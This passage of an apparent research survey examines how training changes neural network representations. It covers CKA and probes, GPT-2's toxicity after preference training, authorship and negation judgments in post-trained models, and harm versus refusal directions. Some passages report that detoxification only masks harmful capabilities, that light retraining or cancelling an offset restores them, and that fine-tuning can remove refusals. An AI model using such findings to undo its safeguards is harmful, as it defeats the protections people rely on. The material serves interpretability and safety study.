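Most networks also have a nonlinear step between layers, which limits the freedom further. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Suppose the two-option network had a ReLU after its hidden layer, and we turned the layer 90 degrees the other way. A's state would be (2, −3), and ReLU would make it (2, 0), erasing the benefit before the readout could use it. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a general result of this kind. If a linear map connects the states of two networks at two neighbouring layers, then each unit that the task really uses in the first of those layers must match a single unit of the other network,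 up to rescaling. This is because ReLU bends a unit's response at zero, and no linear map can remove that bend from the next layer's input. The guarantee covers only as many units as the task requires, so a layer with many spare units keeps much of its freedom.

Braun and colleagues showed that a network's hidden states can change greatly without changing its predictions. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. Ordinary training organised the hidden states by digit, but the researchers then reshaped those for 1,024 images until together they formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set. In language models, the activations that researchers usually compare are running totals to which no ReLU applies directly, so they can still be rotated.

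### Comparing whole layers

The most widely used measure that does not depend on the choice of axes is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. A researcher runs the same inputs through both networks and stores the activations in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and the average subtracted from each column. Then

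$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

CKA measures how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two lists of similarities. It is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Rotating a layer's activations or scaling them all equally leaves CKA at 1, but stretching some directions more than others lowers it.

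Kornblith and colleagues had two reasons for not making the measure invariant to every invertible $Q$. First, such a measure gives the same score to every pair of representations that have at least as many units as there are test inputs, so it would be useless for a language model, whose activations contain thousands of numbers, on a few hundred prompts. Second, plain gradient descent, which moves every weight a small step in the direction that most reduces the error, trains a stretched layer differently but is unaffected by rotation.

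*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses cosine similarity and CKA together. A low cosine with a CKA near 1 suggests a rotation, while a low CKA means that the relations between inputs have changed. Both measures can be calculated by hand for the small network. The table uses four options whose benefit and cost are each one unit above or below average. The benefit direction is the mean state of the two high-benefit options minus the mean state of the two low-benefit ones.

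| Change to the network | Choices | Cosine with old benefit direction | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the hidden layer and readout by 90° | Same | 0 | 1 |
| Stretch cost tenfold in the hidden layer | Same | 1 | 0.71 |
| Remove benefit from the hidden layer | No preference | No direction left | 0.71 |
| Flip the readout | Reversed | 1 | 1 |

Stretching cost and removing benefit give almost the same CKA (0.714 and 0.707), although the network with stretched cost chooses exactly as before and the network without benefit can no longer choose. CKA gives most weight to the directions that vary most in a layer. A value that occupies one direction among thousands contributes very little to it, so a high CKA for a whole layer is weak evidence that a particular value has survived.

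A low CKA is also weak evidence that something was lost. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models that learned to have low CKA when trained to do so, while their outputs stayed very similar.

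Other measures permit different transformations. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested which measures best group 35 vision models by architecture and training method. Measures of geometry did well, with CKA putting the average similarity within a family 3.91 standard deviations above the average between families. Linear predictivity, which allows any linear map between the two representations, separated the families less well. This result supports using CKA to identify what kind of model one has, but it has no bearing on whether two models make the same choices.

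### What could be read and what the network reads

The flipped network seems to contradict a theorem. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. Two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ count as functionally similar for a task $Y$ if neither contains information about $Y$ that the other lacks:

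$$I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)=I(Z_1;Y\mid Z_2)=0.$$

Two representations count as representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input $X$, rather than about $Y$. The correct answer to any fixed task is a function of the input, so two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about every such task. A second version of the theorem covers usable information, which is what a limited kind of readout, such as a linear one, can extract.

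Almudévar and Ortega checked this on 58 vision models and 12,459 pairs of layers. They measured functional similarity by stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained map. As representational similarity approached 1, the chance that a stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy also approached 1. But many pairs with low representational similarity were still functionally similar.

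The theorem is consistent with this example because "functional" refers to what the best possible readout could extract. The original and flipped networks have identical hidden states, so the best readout for benefit is (1, 0) in both, although the flipped network's own readout is (−1, 0). Almudévar and Ortega state that their definition does not require the outputs of two arbitrary readouts to agree. In their experiments, the networks in each pair had learned from the same dataset, so a reversed readout was unlikely.

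*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) makes the same point precise for CKA. For a random target, we can fit the best linear readout to each network, with a penalty on large readout weights, and measure how well the two sets of predictions agree. CKA is this agreement, averaged over targets and normalised. A CKA of 1 thus means that we could fit equally good linear readouts to both layers, but it doesn't show which readout either network uses.

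An intact representation suggests that the old behaviour would be easy to restore. In the small network, restoring it takes a change to one weight, and it may be similarly easy in language models that represent a judgment correctly but use it incorrectly.

### What training leaves behind

These changes were all made by hand, and training might never produce them. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) looked for differences that arise in training itself, using 20 pairs of small image networks. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned to recognise the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and its partner learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence. The difference score was 1 minus the average CKA between the partners at two layers, so a score of 0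 would mean identical geometry.

Sixteen pairs came to match in accuracy, with both networks reaching at least 97% and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their average score at that point was 0.139. Five new pairs trained for 50,000 steps, and their score was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 at the end. The rise may be chance, but the score showed no sign of decaying toward zero. The effect also appeared when the two early tasks were upright digits and digits turned on their side, so it does not require the early tasks to have different labels.

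After 10,000 steps, the partners had similar average error rates (1.4% and 1.5%) but disagreed on 2.7% of the test images, so most of their mistakes were on different images. Mutlu also did not include pairs that learned the digits in the same order from differently shuffled images, which would show how much CKA varies between runs when task order is fixed. That comparison matters because, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues, raw similarity scores are hard to interpret without a chance level. The experiment is stronger evidence that similarly accurate networks can differ internally than that task order caused the difference.

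Mutlu also fitted new linear readouts to the frozen networks. With 500 labelled images per digit, the partners' readouts differed in accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. With 25 per digit, the gap was about one point, though that could be due to chance. The two networks held nearly the same readable information, but one may have held it in a form that was easier to learn from.

Language models also retain traces of their training order. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions about people with made-up names, one set after another. A probe could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names not used to train the probe. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, newly trained probes still reached about 63%, where guessing gives 50%. This is probably because training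 does not push the model to remove a distinction that does no harm.

Such traces can affect later training. In *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same image network on different second tasks, then gave them all identical training. In all eight combinations of network and dataset, each copy's later changes favoured the directions in which its own second task had moved it.

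The small network shows how a difference with no present effect can matter later. Multiply its hidden layer by 3 and divide its readout by 3. The choices, the cosine and the CKA are all unaffected. Now take one small step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, on the same data. If $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the overall weights $W_2W_1$, and $c$ is the factor by which we scaled the hidden layer, those weights change by about

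$$-\eta\left(c^2+\frac{1}{c^2}\right)g.$$

The bracketed term equals 2 in the original network and about 9.1 in the rescaled one, so the same lesson moves the rescaled network more than four times as far.

The hidden states in that example differ in size. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) built two small recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, with identical activity and outputs, even when the inputs were noisy. When both were trained on the same task, one stalled for a while and the other did not, because they differed in relations among the weights that have no effect on current activity. In nonlinear networks, these relations could also be used to tell which of two tasks a network had learned earlier, even after later training had given all the networks the same outputs.

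A value could therefore meet both criteria in two networks and still be affected differently by the next round of training. Training copies of both networks and comparing them would test this directly.

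## Toxic language in GPT-2 after preference training

Real training can also change a network's behaviour while barely changing its weights. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed this for GPT-2-medium, a small language model from 2019, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used direct preference optimisation to make the model write less toxic text (insults, slurs, swearing and sexual abuse), then looked for what had changed inside it.

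Toxic language is a fairly weak proxy for a value. GPT-2 only continues text, and we can infer little about what a system favours more broadly from a habit of finishing sentences with swear words. But the habit is a lasting disposition that software can score. In this case, the developer also wants to remove the old disposition rather than preserve it.

### Where GPT-2 keeps its toxic words

Each layer of GPT-2 has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward part has 4,096 neurons, each with two vectors in the weights. The key vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ determines when neuron $i$ responds, and the value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ is what the neuron then adds to the activation. "Value" is a technical word here, as in a look-up table that pairs keys with values, and has nothing to do with favouring one outcome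 over another. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, the layer adds

$$\sum_{i} m_i\,\mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i),$$

where $\phi$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers near zero. A value vector raises the probability of words whose own vectors point in a similar direction, so a researcher can list the words that each neuron promotes.

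To find the toxic value vectors, Lee and colleagues first trained a probe on a public set of 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe's direction. One in layer 19 promoted swear words, and one in layer 12 promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

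These vectors affect what the model writes. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-2 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke very toxic text, and used an automated service to estimate how likely a reader was to find each continuation toxic. The average score was 0.453. Subtracting the layer 19 vector from the model's last-layer activations lowered it to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

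### The learned offset

Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences for the preference training. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one was its output when steered toward toxicity with the probe. Training reduced the toxicity score to 0.208, with little loss of fluency. Before training, the model's most likely next word after "Holy" was an expletive. Afterwards it was "cow", though the expletive was still the fourth most likely.

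Yet every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, an angle of less than about 8 degrees. This is weaker evidence of preservation than it looks, because the weights responsible for the new behaviour also stayed above 0.99. The changes to individual vectors were small, but together they more than halved the toxicity score.

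What changed was how strongly the toxic neurons responded. Lee and colleagues compared the activations that reach a toxic neuron before and after training and found a consistent shift, which they called an offset. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the offset, the neuron's input becomes

$$(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})\cdot\mathbf{k} = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k} + \boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{k}.$$

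Suppose the input to a neuron that promotes swear words was 2 and the offset contributes −3. The new input is −1, so the neuron now does almost nothing. Its key and value vectors are intact, but the activation no longer enters the region that triggers the neuron.

The offset comes from many tiny changes in earlier layers. Surprisingly, most value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 moved in the *opposite* direction to the offset. These shifts still produce the offset because most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation. If a neuron's value vector shifts by $\mathbf{d}$ and its activation is −0.1, the shift changes the neuron's output by $-0.1\,\mathbf{d}$, which points the other way. Thousands of these small changes add up to the offset.

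Lee and colleagues suspect that the change is small and widely spread because preference training penalises straying from the reference model. They contrast this result with an earlier experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on artificial tasks produced localised changes in late layers. Lee and colleagues also restored the old behaviour almost exactly to its original level (0.458) without further training.

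### How much the toxic neurons explain

Lee and colleagues attribute the fall in toxicity to the offset, which keeps toxic neurons quiet. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which Andrew Lee co-wrote, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the fall this explains. They repeated the preference training on GPT-2-medium and three larger models, and in each they took the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe. In the model from before preference training, they then set only those neurons to their average activations from after it. This patch lowered toxicity less than the training did, so quieting toxic neurons is not the whole mechanism.

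It accounted for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Counting only neurons that clearly promote toxic words gave 20% in GPT-2 and 2% or less in the others. The patch uses one average per neuron, so it ignores changes that depend on the prompt, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

The rest of the reduction came from small changes across the whole network. Between 52% and 58% of all feed-forward neurons wrote less in the toxic direction after training, and the others wrote more, so the improvement is the total decrease minus the total increase. A neuron reduces toxicity by becoming less active if its value vector points toward toxicity, or by becoming more active if its value vector points away from it. Yang and colleagues split each of these two types by whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before training,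 and patched all four resulting groups together.

| Toxicity score | GPT-2-medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After preference training | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Before, with 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Before, with all four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

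Patching the four groups brings the score close to the trained model's or below it. This is partly because Yang and colleagues included only neurons that had moved away from toxicity and left out those that had moved toward it. The result still shows that changes in feed-forward neurons are enough to produce most of the effect.

Patching only the positively active neurons that point toward toxicity gave GPT-2 a toxicity score of 0.407. Also patching the negatively active neurons that point *away* from toxicity lowered the score to 0.216, almost the trained model's score. The earlier account therefore missed much of what training did to GPT-2, which was to weaken a slight pull toward toxicity from neurons that would not be labeled toxic.

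Yang and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues that training barely changes the individual weights and that the ability to write toxic text survives. They write that training leaves harmful capabilities "merely thinly masked", and infer that a small disruption anywhere in the network, not only in its toxic neurons, could bring back the old behaviour.

### What later work confirms and revises

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps the idea of a bypass. The closest match to the offset comes from *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025). They trained Llama-2-7B on two general sets of human preferences, then compared the shift in each test prompt's final activation with the average shift over all prompts. Most of the cosines were in the high 0.9s, so training had moved most prompts' activations in nearly the same direction.

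Their theoretical argument for this is weaker than the measurement. If $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the final activation and $\mathbf{e}_{+}$ and $\mathbf{e}_{-}$ are the output vectors of a preferred and a rejected word, then

$$\log\pi(y_+\mid x)-\log\pi(y_-\mid x)=\mathbf{h}(x)\cdot(\mathbf{e}_{+}-\mathbf{e}_{-}).$$

Training therefore pushes the activation along the difference between the two words. But as *MetaSteer* (2026) points out, that difference changes with every pair of words, so the equation alone does not imply one common direction. For longer answers, the equation holds exactly only at the first word where they differ.

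Raina and colleagues conclude that preference training teaches a model how to behave, not what to believe. This does not show that a value is missing, because a value is a tendency to act. It matters more that the shift is almost identical for every prompt, because the causal-role criterion requires a state that rises in some situations and not in others. The shift is more like a change in how easily the model's existing states lead to certain words than like a new value.

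Lee and Yang both focused on feed-forward neurons, but attention also contributes to toxicity. In *CausalDetox* (2026), switching off 36 of Llama-3-8B's attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers, reduced toxicity by 16.4%. Those heads were chosen by ranking heads on their estimated causal effect. Ranking them by how well a probe could detect toxicity from each head was unreliable, and switching off the top 12 in that ranking raised toxicity by 3.1%. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also treats toxicity as spread across layers. This fits Yang and colleagues' results better than a small set of toxic neurons does, though the paper still cites the bypass account.

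It is less certain that toxicity stays as readable as before. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B on pairs of replies to toxic comments. When a text classifier chose the preferred replies, the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%, and new probes trained on the resulting model detected toxicity with an AUC of only 0.770. When a probe chose the preferred replies, the share fell to 14%, but new probes reached 0.926. A model that writes fewer toxic replies gives a new probe fewer examples to learn from, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap because the two models wrote similar numbers of them. Models that behave similarly may therefore differ considerably in how readable their toxicity is. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and describe their results as noisy.

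### Gone, or present and blocked

By the representational criterion, GPT-2 still has the old disposition, because the toxic vectors and their keys have hardly changed. The causal-role criterion is only partly met. A toxic value vector still promotes the same words whenever its neuron fires, but the prompts that used to make the neuron fire now activate it much less. The whole model's toxicity score fell by 54%, so the old disposition is weaker but has not disappeared.

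Philosophers call a disposition that is present but blocked a masked disposition. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces to Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, is a fragile glass in packing material. The glass would not break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile, because the packing interrupts the process by which a blow would break it and leaves the glass unchanged. A fink removes the disposition when it is tested, such as a device that makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it.

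A separate program that deleted swear words from a chatbot's replies would be an ordinary mask, since the chatbot would be as disposed to swear as before. GPT-2's offset is a harder case because it is part of the network, and philosophers disagree about whether a thing can mask its own dispositions. Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial Dispositionalism*, argues that it can. Her example is a poisonous berry that is safe to swallow whole because its skin is indigestible.

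Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reject other philosophers' suggestion that a person who tries to follow a rule but sometimes makes mistakes has a disposition to follow it correctly, which other dispositions mask. They reply that some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and belong to the person, so we shouldn't credit the person with the underlying one. The offset fits that description because it is in the weights and affects every run. By their reasoning, the retrained GPT-2 lacks whatever part of the old disposition the offset suppresses, though by Ashwell's it could still have that part.

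We can resolve part of this dispute by stating the circumstances more exactly. Sungho Choi holds that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without the packing, and David Lewis leaned toward the same description. Similarly, GPT-2 is now only weakly disposed to swear on the test prompts, but is strongly disposed to swear on them if something cancels the offset. Both claims about GPT-2 can be true whichever side is right about masks. The first is the better guide to what the model currently favours, and the second is the better guide to what could go wrong later.

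Experiments can still help to decide whether "masked" is a good description. A mask has to be distinguishable from the thing it blocks. Lee and colleagues' account meets this condition because the offset arises in earlier layers than the toxic vectors. The condition is much harder to meet in Yang and colleagues' account, where training adjusts almost every neuron and many of the neurons that reduce toxicity also helped to produce it. If the same weights both produce and suppress toxicity, there may be no fact about whether the original mechanism is still intact. The masked reading would gain support if reversing a small set of the changes restored the old behaviour without affecting anything else.

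Restoring the behaviour doesn't by itself show that training only masked the disposition, because the intervention may have created it. A rubber ball shatters if it gets cold enough, but that does not make it fragile at room temperature. In GPT-2, average toxicity returned almost exactly to its old level, which is good evidence for a mask. The evidence would be stronger if the model returned to the same words on the same prompts, and if the same intervention did not produce toxicity in a model that had never learned toxic language.

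Retraining can also test whether a disposition was only masked, since a masked disposition should come back faster than a new one forms. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) compared direct preference optimisation with a method that also trains the model to make its internal states for toxic and harmless text indistinguishable. Direct preference optimisation reduced GPT-2-medium's toxicity score from 0.513 to 0.224, and the other method reduced it to 0.206. After a little further training on toxic text, the scores rose to 0.357 and 0.294, undoing 46% of the first reduction and 29% of the second. Further training on harmless text barely raised either score.

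The difference suggests that ordinary preference training leaves more of the old disposition in place than the more thorough method, which did not remove it completely either. Some of each rise may come from new learning. Giving the same toxic examples to a model whose pretraining data contained no toxic text would show how much.

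## Truth and authorship: judgments a model represents but misreads

Preference training left GPT-2's toxic vectors in place but weakened their effect on the model's text. Such a gap between internal states and output is easier to measure for a judgment with a right answer, because a researcher can score both against the same standard. Laubrock did this for two judgments: whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and whether a statement is true. The tests covered six openly available base models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, and their post-trained versions. Neither judgment is a value, but the experiments show in unusual detail how training changes what a model does with something it represents.

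### Who wrote the text

The authorship tests used German texts: 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. People wrote some of the texts, and AI systems wrote counterparts on the same topics. Laubrock prompted each model for a one-word answer, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI), and measured how far it leaned toward "KI" by subtracting the log-probability of "Mensch" from that of "KI".

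The score for these leanings is d-prime, a measure from the psychology of perception. It starts from the AUC, here the chance that the model leans further toward "KI" on a random AI text than on a random human one:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;z(\text{AUC}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d-prime of 0 is chance, and a d-prime of 1 means that the model orders about 76% of pairs correctly. A negative score means that it orders most pairs the wrong way round. A general habit of answering "human" does not affect d-prime, because the habit shifts every text equally. This matters here, since in 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same one-word answer to more than 95% of the texts.

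Linear probes separated the two classes well, with a median d-prime of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well, so the probes were probably picking up vocabulary and style rather than any deep notion of authorship. The models made little use of these cues in their own answers. Many of their d-prime scores were close to zero, and the post-trained Qwen3-8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments, meaning it leaned the wrong way in about three pairs out of four.

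Post-training lowered the answers' d-prime by 0.34 on average across the six model families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). A model that started at chance would then order about 40% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The decline appeared in 14 of 18 combinations of model and text type, but in only 8 under all three prompt wordings that Laubrock tried. Where developers had released intermediate versions, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, for example, the Apertus model's d-prime fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at that stage and then stayed there.

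A score below zero could come from a flipped readout, as in the small network, but it could also come from a difference between the texts. A probe that Laubrock trained on the newspaper segments ordered the chats the wrong way round, with a median d-prime of −0.46 in the Gemma models. Some signs of AI authorship in news are signs of human authorship in chat messages. A model that applied one fixed rule to every text could therefore do well on one set and worse than chance on another.

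### Whether a negated statement is true

For the second judgment, Laubrock used 748 pairs of statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", with one true and one false statement in each pair. Probes at the last token of the prompt separated true from false perfectly in all six base models, for a d-prime of 4.54, the maximum for a set of this size. After post-training, the probes still scored at least 4.31. The models' answers did not separate true from false as well as the probes did.

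| d-prime of answers on negated statements | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training fixed the answers wherever the base model had answered poorly. The Gemma figures are less reliable than the rest because the Gemma base models put about a quarter or less of their probability on the two answer words.

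Another probe suggests what the poor answers were based on. Laubrock trained it on plain statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India") and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus it got the order backwards (−1.28 and −1.43), as if it registered only whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the same test gave 0.69 and 3.05. A probe could find the truth of negated statements both before and after fine-tuning, but the way the models represented truth had changed, so whether the representation "survived" depends on which of the two probes one uses.

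### Where the change sits

Laubrock located the changes with two interventions. The first, model stitching, joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. The two parts need no trained map between them because both versions descend from the same weights. If post-training had altered only a last step that produces the answer, the result would depend on which version supplied the upper layers.

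On the textbook summaries, Apertus with its first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, slightly above the base model's 0.43. The reverse combination scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first six fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the whole decline. But stitched models can behave differently from both of the models they combine. Apertus scored 0.73, higher than either original model, when a single fine-tuned layer was placed beneath the base model's upper layers. Stitching therefore shows which weights are enough to produce a difference, but not where the model computes it.

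Activation patching can also test the parts of a prompt separately. Laubrock copied internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions, either at the tokens of the text or at the tokens after it, which contain the question and the answer cue. At layer 16 of Apertus, exchanging the text states left both scores almost unchanged, while exchanging the question states moved the base model's score from 0.43 to −0.42 and the fine-tuned model's from −0.04 to 0.41. The two versions' representations of the text were therefore interchangeable at that depth, but the versions used them differently.

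When Laubrock inserted the fine-tuned Apertus model's text states into the base model at lower layers (2 to 12), they reproduced 22% to 46% of the decline. In OLMo 2, the text states reproduced none of it at any layer.

The negated statements gave the clearest case of a changed representation. Laubrock inserted the fine-tuned OLMo 2's states for the statement itself into the otherwise unchanged base model at layer 12, which transferred 82% of the repair. The base model's upper layers could already use a well-encoded negation but had not been receiving one. Putting the statement before the question, so that the model processed it without knowing the task, gave nearly the same result (75%). The states for the statement carried less of the repair in the other three models Laubrock traced, at most 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. In all four models, the repair was located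 at the positions after the statement by the middle of the network.

"Represented but misread" describes OLMo 2's authorship result well but its negation result poorly. In the negation case, the probe scored perfectly but missed a change in the representation that greatly affected the model's answers.

### Two thousand labelled examples

Laubrock tested whether training data can set the direction of the readout by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 authorship judgments of German news texts. The labels were correct in one condition, random in another, and in a third followed a stereotype that formal writing comes from AI. There were also two control conditions, one with no added judgments and one that asked about the topic of the same texts instead of their authorship.

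| d-prime of answers after fine-tuning | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| New news texts of the same kind | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on news and textbooks but made the answers on chats worse than chance. The base model's probes still worked almost as well at the text's tokens, so the training had mostly changed which information the model used to answer.

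Laubrock then checked this on individual texts. A probe for AI authorship in news, fitted in the base model before this training, scored each chat message. Answers from models trained on correct labels followed those scores (a rank correlation of 0.68), while answers from models trained on random labels did not (0.04). A classifier using only the words of the same news texts predicted the answers less well (0.32). The training had connected the answer to a signal that the model already represented, and the answer kept following that signal on chats, where it pointed the wrong way.

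This does not explain the original decline. The ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it, perhaps because they made up only 2% of the data OLMo 2's developers used. A search of that full dataset found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true and none to judge authorship, which fits the idea that post-training improves the readouts it gives practice in. But a keyword search of two models' training data is weak evidence.

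### Readable and used

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what probes could read in a small vision transformer with what patching showed the model used, and found mismatches in both directions. They trained the model to count squares and rectangles. It cuts an image into pieces, processes each as a token, and uses a separate summary token to output the count.

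In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from the object tokens. Yet when Huang and Chang copied one object's state from a two-object image into the matching place in a one-object image, the answer changed from 1 to 2. In the last layers, probes read the count from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those states did not change the answer. Probes could read the count just as well from the summary token by the middle layers, but that token affected the answer only near the end. The images were artificial, and because the probes were linear, the object tokens in the middle layers may hold the count in a form that a better probe could read. Even so, a researcher who relied on these probes would have looked for the count in the wrong place.

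A similar mismatch appears in a language model, where Tiwari and colleagues split a truth probe into finer features. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe changed few answers, but it moved the probe's score about five times as much as removing the features that the model also used. A probe can still be a useful guide to what the model uses. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by both the probe's weights and how active each feature was on real statements, those features flipped 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% when they used the weights alone.

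### Faded, rotated or no longer read

Losing influence can mean several things inside a network. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, set out a framework that separates them. They treat a layer's activation as a sum of feature vectors $\boldsymbol{\phi}_i$, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. Later layers recover a concept with a readout vector $\mathbf{r}_i$. How much of the layer a feature has to itself is its allocated capacity,

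$$C_i=\frac{(\boldsymbol{\phi}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}_i)^2}{\sum_j(\boldsymbol{\phi}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}_j)^2},$$

which is 1 when the feature is perpendicular to all the others.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions, a concept lies along (1, 0), an unrelated one lies along (0, 1), and the readout for the first concept is (1, 0). If the first concept fades to (0.3, 0), the readout receives 30% of the old signal. If the concept instead rotates 60° toward the other one, the readout receives half the signal and the concept's capacity drops from 1 to 0.57. If the readout turns to (0, 1), it receives nothing from the concept, even though the feature has not changed.

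These losses differ in how easily training can undo them. Masip and colleagues argue that later layers cannot recover lost capacity, whereas a misaligned readout can be realigned. Rotation may cause either kind of loss. When all the features in a layer rotate together, as in the small network's 90-degree rotation, their capacities do not change and only the readouts need realigning. When one feature rotates into directions that other features use, some of the damage may be permanent, especially in a layer that stores more features than it has dimensions.

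Laubrock's authorship results contain all three. At the tokens of the text, old probes still worked, so the information had neither faded nor rotated much, but the model no longer used it properly in its answer. At the last token, old probes lost 0.7 to 1.9 points of d-prime in the upper layers, which suggests rotation. Newly trained probes also did worse there in four of the six families, at least on some texts, which suggests fading.

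Fading can dominate in other settings. Masip and colleagues trained a vision transformer on five image tasks in a row, then built new readouts that followed the old features to their new positions. This restored accuracy on the first task but hardly on the others, so misalignment did not cause most of the loss. The demonstration was small and relied on a tool that finds features only approximately.

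The order of these losses also matters. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which several expressions can stand for the same symbol, then continued training on text that used only half of the expressions. The models soon stopped producing the deleted expressions. They still treated those expressions as equivalent to the surviving ones in prompts, and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. Halving the learning rate doubles the time to the first loss but quadruples the time to the second, because the second comes from random drift in the weights. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation between the two losses in a model they pretrained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

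*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) describes a comparable split for facts. A model can lose access to facts, which training can reverse, but individual facts can also slowly erode, which training cannot reverse. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update brought back old facts that had seemed lost. If values behave the same way, a value that disappears from behaviour soon after retraining is probably still represented, but one that has gone unused through very long retraining may not be.

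Luo's grammar models also kept one role of a feature while losing another. The deleted expressions still helped them interpret text that they no longer generated. Something similar can happen with harmful requests.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A model that refuses a request for a bomb recipe may represent both that the request is harmful and that it is about to decline. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models encode these along different directions. Steering along the harm direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harmfulness. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely affected their internal judgment that those instructions were harmful.

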